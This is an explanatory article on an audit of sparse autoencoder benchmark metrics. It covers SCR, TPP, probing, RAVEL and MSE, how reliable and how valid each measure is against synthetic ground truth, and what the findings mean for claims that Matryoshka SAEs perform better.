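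SCR correlated reasonably well when it used ten latents, but it failed another check. Chanin built a perfect dictionary from the 4,096 most common true features, with latents that fired at the right strengths. On SCR with ten latents, it scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. One possible reason is that the unwanted cue in these tests was a single feature or a pair of features, so the perfect dictionary needed only one or two latents to represent it. The test still ablated ten, and removing the other eight or nine may have damaged information that the classifier needed. An SAE that spread the cue over ten latents wouldn't have had this problem. Whatever the cause, researchers who kept improving their SAEs' SCR scores could eventually move away from the true features, as they could with reconstruction error.

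TPP with ten latents had almost no correlation with MCC. The correlation was stronger when the test used features outside the 4,096 that the SAEs were expected to learn, even though a good measure should have shown no correlation for those features.

However, the result for TPP depends heavily on the synthetic data. Chanin repeated the test on three variants in which features fired more often, less often or with more variable strength. The correlation between TPP and MCC was between 0.65 and 0.77, against 0.18 for the standard data when calculated in the same way. Each variant had only nine SAEs, including three deliberately broken ones and the perfect dictionary, which made a high correlation easier to reach. SCR was also inconsistent, and its correlation ranged from −0.10 to 0.90 among the five normally trained SAEs for each variant.

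SCR also depends on the batch size used to train its classifier, which researchers would normally regard as a technical choice with no bearing on which SAE is better. Across all the SAEs in the main test, including the broken and perfect ones, SCR's correlation with MCC was 0.79 at the standard batch size of 16 and 0.54 at a batch size of 64.

### Measures that ignore the decoder

Another experiment in the audit shows a gap in the measures that did well. Chanin took a Gemma Scope SAE with about 16,000 latents and shuffled its decoder directions. Each latent still fired on the same text but now added another latent's direction to the reconstruction. He scored this SAE on a reduced version of the benchmark, along with an SAE that had random weights but about the same L0 as the original.

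| Measure | Original | Shuffled decoder | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default probing | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| sae-probes | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.745 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| RAVEL, overall | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |
| SCR, 10 latents | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| TPP, 10 latents | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |

Probing and automated interpretability depend only on when latents fire, so shuffling the decoder didn't affect their scores. The shuffled SAE would be useless for reconstructing or editing activations, but its ranking on these measures wouldn't change. SCR and TPP, the two measures Chanin advises against, detected the damage. Of the task-based measures he recommends, only RAVEL detected it, and SAEBench's version works only with Gemma 2 2B.

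Trained SAEs with good encoders usually have good decoders too, which is probably why probing scores still tracked MCC on the synthetic data. But a new training method could improve one at the expense of the other, and sae-probes would measure only the effect on the encoder.

### Precision and validity

No task-based measure separated SAEs as cleanly as MSE did. Chanin divided the spread in scores across the two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka SAEs by the fluctuations between checkpoints. A ratio of 1 means that the SAEs differ no more than a single SAE does from one checkpoint to the next. The ratio was 14 for MSE, between 5 and 7 for sae-probes, 2.6 for RAVEL's overall score and 1.8 for automated interpretability. SCR did fairly well, at 3.5 to 3.9, when it used 20 latents or fewer.

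He then tried a harder comparison, between four versions of the Matryoshka design. At each training step, the SAE had to reconstruct activations from the full dictionary and also from one, two, three or four smaller groups of latents, depending on the version. The sizes of these groups were drawn at random. He trained each version from three seeds and calculated how much of the variation in each score came from the version, the seed and the checkpoint. The version accounted for more than 20% of the variation in only seven of 34 scores. Noise alone would produce a share above 20% less than once in a thousand times.

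The seven were MSE, explained variance, the cosine similarity between activations and reconstructions, the share of latents that ever fire, sae-probes with one latent and with five, and RAVEL's overall score. The first three are closely related, so the list contains fewer than seven independent measures. For nine of the 34 scores, each seed produced a different winner. Chanin noted that random rankings would often give the same result, so this count illustrates the problem but adds no separate evidence.

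The measures also disagreed with one another. Among the four very different SAEs, the average correlation between two measures' rankings was 0.44. Among the four similar ones it was 0.08, and the rankings from default probing with one latent tended to conflict with those from default probing with ten. The disagreement over the similar SAEs doesn't prove that the measures are at fault, because those four may be about equally good, and then even a perfect measure would find little difference between them.

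MSE is precise because it averages over a large number of tokens, requires no trained classifier or choice of concepts, and is minimised directly in training. These properties don't make it a better guide to whether latents match features. The share of latents that ever fire distinguished the similar SAEs best, with 78% of its variation coming from differences between versions, but few researchers would choose an SAE on that basis alone.

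In the audit, two precise measures gave conflicting results. In all three seeds, MSE was best for the version with one smaller group, while the sae-probes score with five latents was best for the version with two. The MSE result is expected from the training loss, because each additional group shifts weight away from the full dictionary's reconstruction. Both rankings are repeatable, but that can't show which version has the better latents. On the synthetic data, where the true features are known, the matching pursuit SAEs had the best reconstruction but poor latents.

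### What remains of the case for Matryoshka

After the audit, Matryoshka's five wins in SAEBench deserve different weights.

The TPP result is the weakest. With 20 latents ablated, TPP averaged 0.045 on the large Gemma SAE, and the smallest gap it could reliably detect was about 0.063. A single comparison therefore can't establish a lead over an SAE with that average score unless the other SAE scores more than twice as high. The lead on one-latent probing was slight, and the default version of that test can't reliably detect a gap below 0.035.

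The SCR result is harder to explain as noise. With 20 latents, the same SAE averaged 0.263 and the smallest reliable gap was about 0.03. A 30% lead, the lower end of SAEBench's estimate, would be about 0.08. The lead also appeared at several L0 values, each with separately trained SAEs. SCR correlated positively with the ground truth at 20 latents, so the lead is slight evidence in Matryoshka's favour. But SCR also scored 11 flawed SAEs above a perfect one, so the lead doesn't establish that Matryoshka's latents are closer to the model's features. Chanin recommends not using SCR at all, which is sensible for new work but stricter than necessary for interpreting old results.

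The absorption result largely stands, because the audit didn't examine that measure and Matryoshka's lead over BatchTopK was very large. The RAVEL result also stands, but nobody can check RAVEL against known features, since it needs a real language model to edit. In one of Korznikov and colleagues' experiments, an SAE with a nearly random decoder also matched a fully trained one on RAVEL.

The evidence from *SynthSAEBench* doesn't depend on SCR or TPP, but the rival ranking shows that training details affect it. The remaining results support the claim that Matryoshka SAEs keep general concepts more intact, but give less support to the broader claim that they are better overall.

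### Limits of the audit

The tests of training and the tests of similar SAEs both used one layer of one language model, Gemma 2 2B. Each of the four SAEs with different designs was trained once. The similar SAEs were each trained three times, the minimum for this kind of analysis, and on only 300 million tokens, so their scores might not have settled.

The ground-truth test covers only three kinds of measure. It used 92 synthetic probing tasks instead of real datasets, so it supports the idea behind sae-probes but can't validate its 113 datasets. Automated interpretability needs real text, so Chanin could test it only for noise and for its behaviour during training.

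Using *SynthSAEBench* as the standard is also somewhat circular. The paper argues that its synthetic data are realistic partly because they reproduce results from language models, including the success of Matryoshka SAEs on SAEBench. That success came partly from SCR and TPP, two metrics that the audit uses the synthetic data to reject. If they are as poor as the audit suggests, their agreement with the synthetic results is weaker evidence that the data are realistic. The other reproduced results, such as the advantage of ordinary probes over SAEs, don't have this problem. *SynthSAEBench* describes the benchmark as a lower bound, meaning that a design that fails under such favourable conditions is unlikely to work on a language model. Success on the benchmark is less informative, because real features may have properties that it doesn't simulate.

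### Benchmarks since the audit

Later papers vary in how closely their methods fit the audit's advice. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* uses sae-probes and RAVEL, both of which the audit recommends. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) uses the default probing tasks. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (August 2026) still treats a higher TPP score as the sign of a better SAE.

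Chanin thinks the suite can be repaired. Based on the success of sae-probes, he suggests using many more datasets, since SCR and TPP have only two each, and training the classifiers in each test more carefully. He also recommends replacing random samples of latents with a selection that other researchers can reproduce.

Other papers have proposed different evaluations. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* is built around "atomic interpretable units" and looks for redundant latents and latents with several meanings. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) covers image models, where reconstruction measures apply unchanged but tests of meaning need visual concepts. It describes an earlier benchmark that combines distinct objects into one image and checks whether each kind of object has its own latent. It notes that SAEs still lack a test with known answers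 for more complex images.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey from September 2026, sorts evidence into six levels by the claim it can support, from showing that a feature is present in the activations to explaining the network's computation. Claims near the top require changing the feature and measuring how the network's behaviour changes. A successful probe belongs near the bottom, so sae-probes, the most reliable measure in the audit, supports one of the weakest claims.
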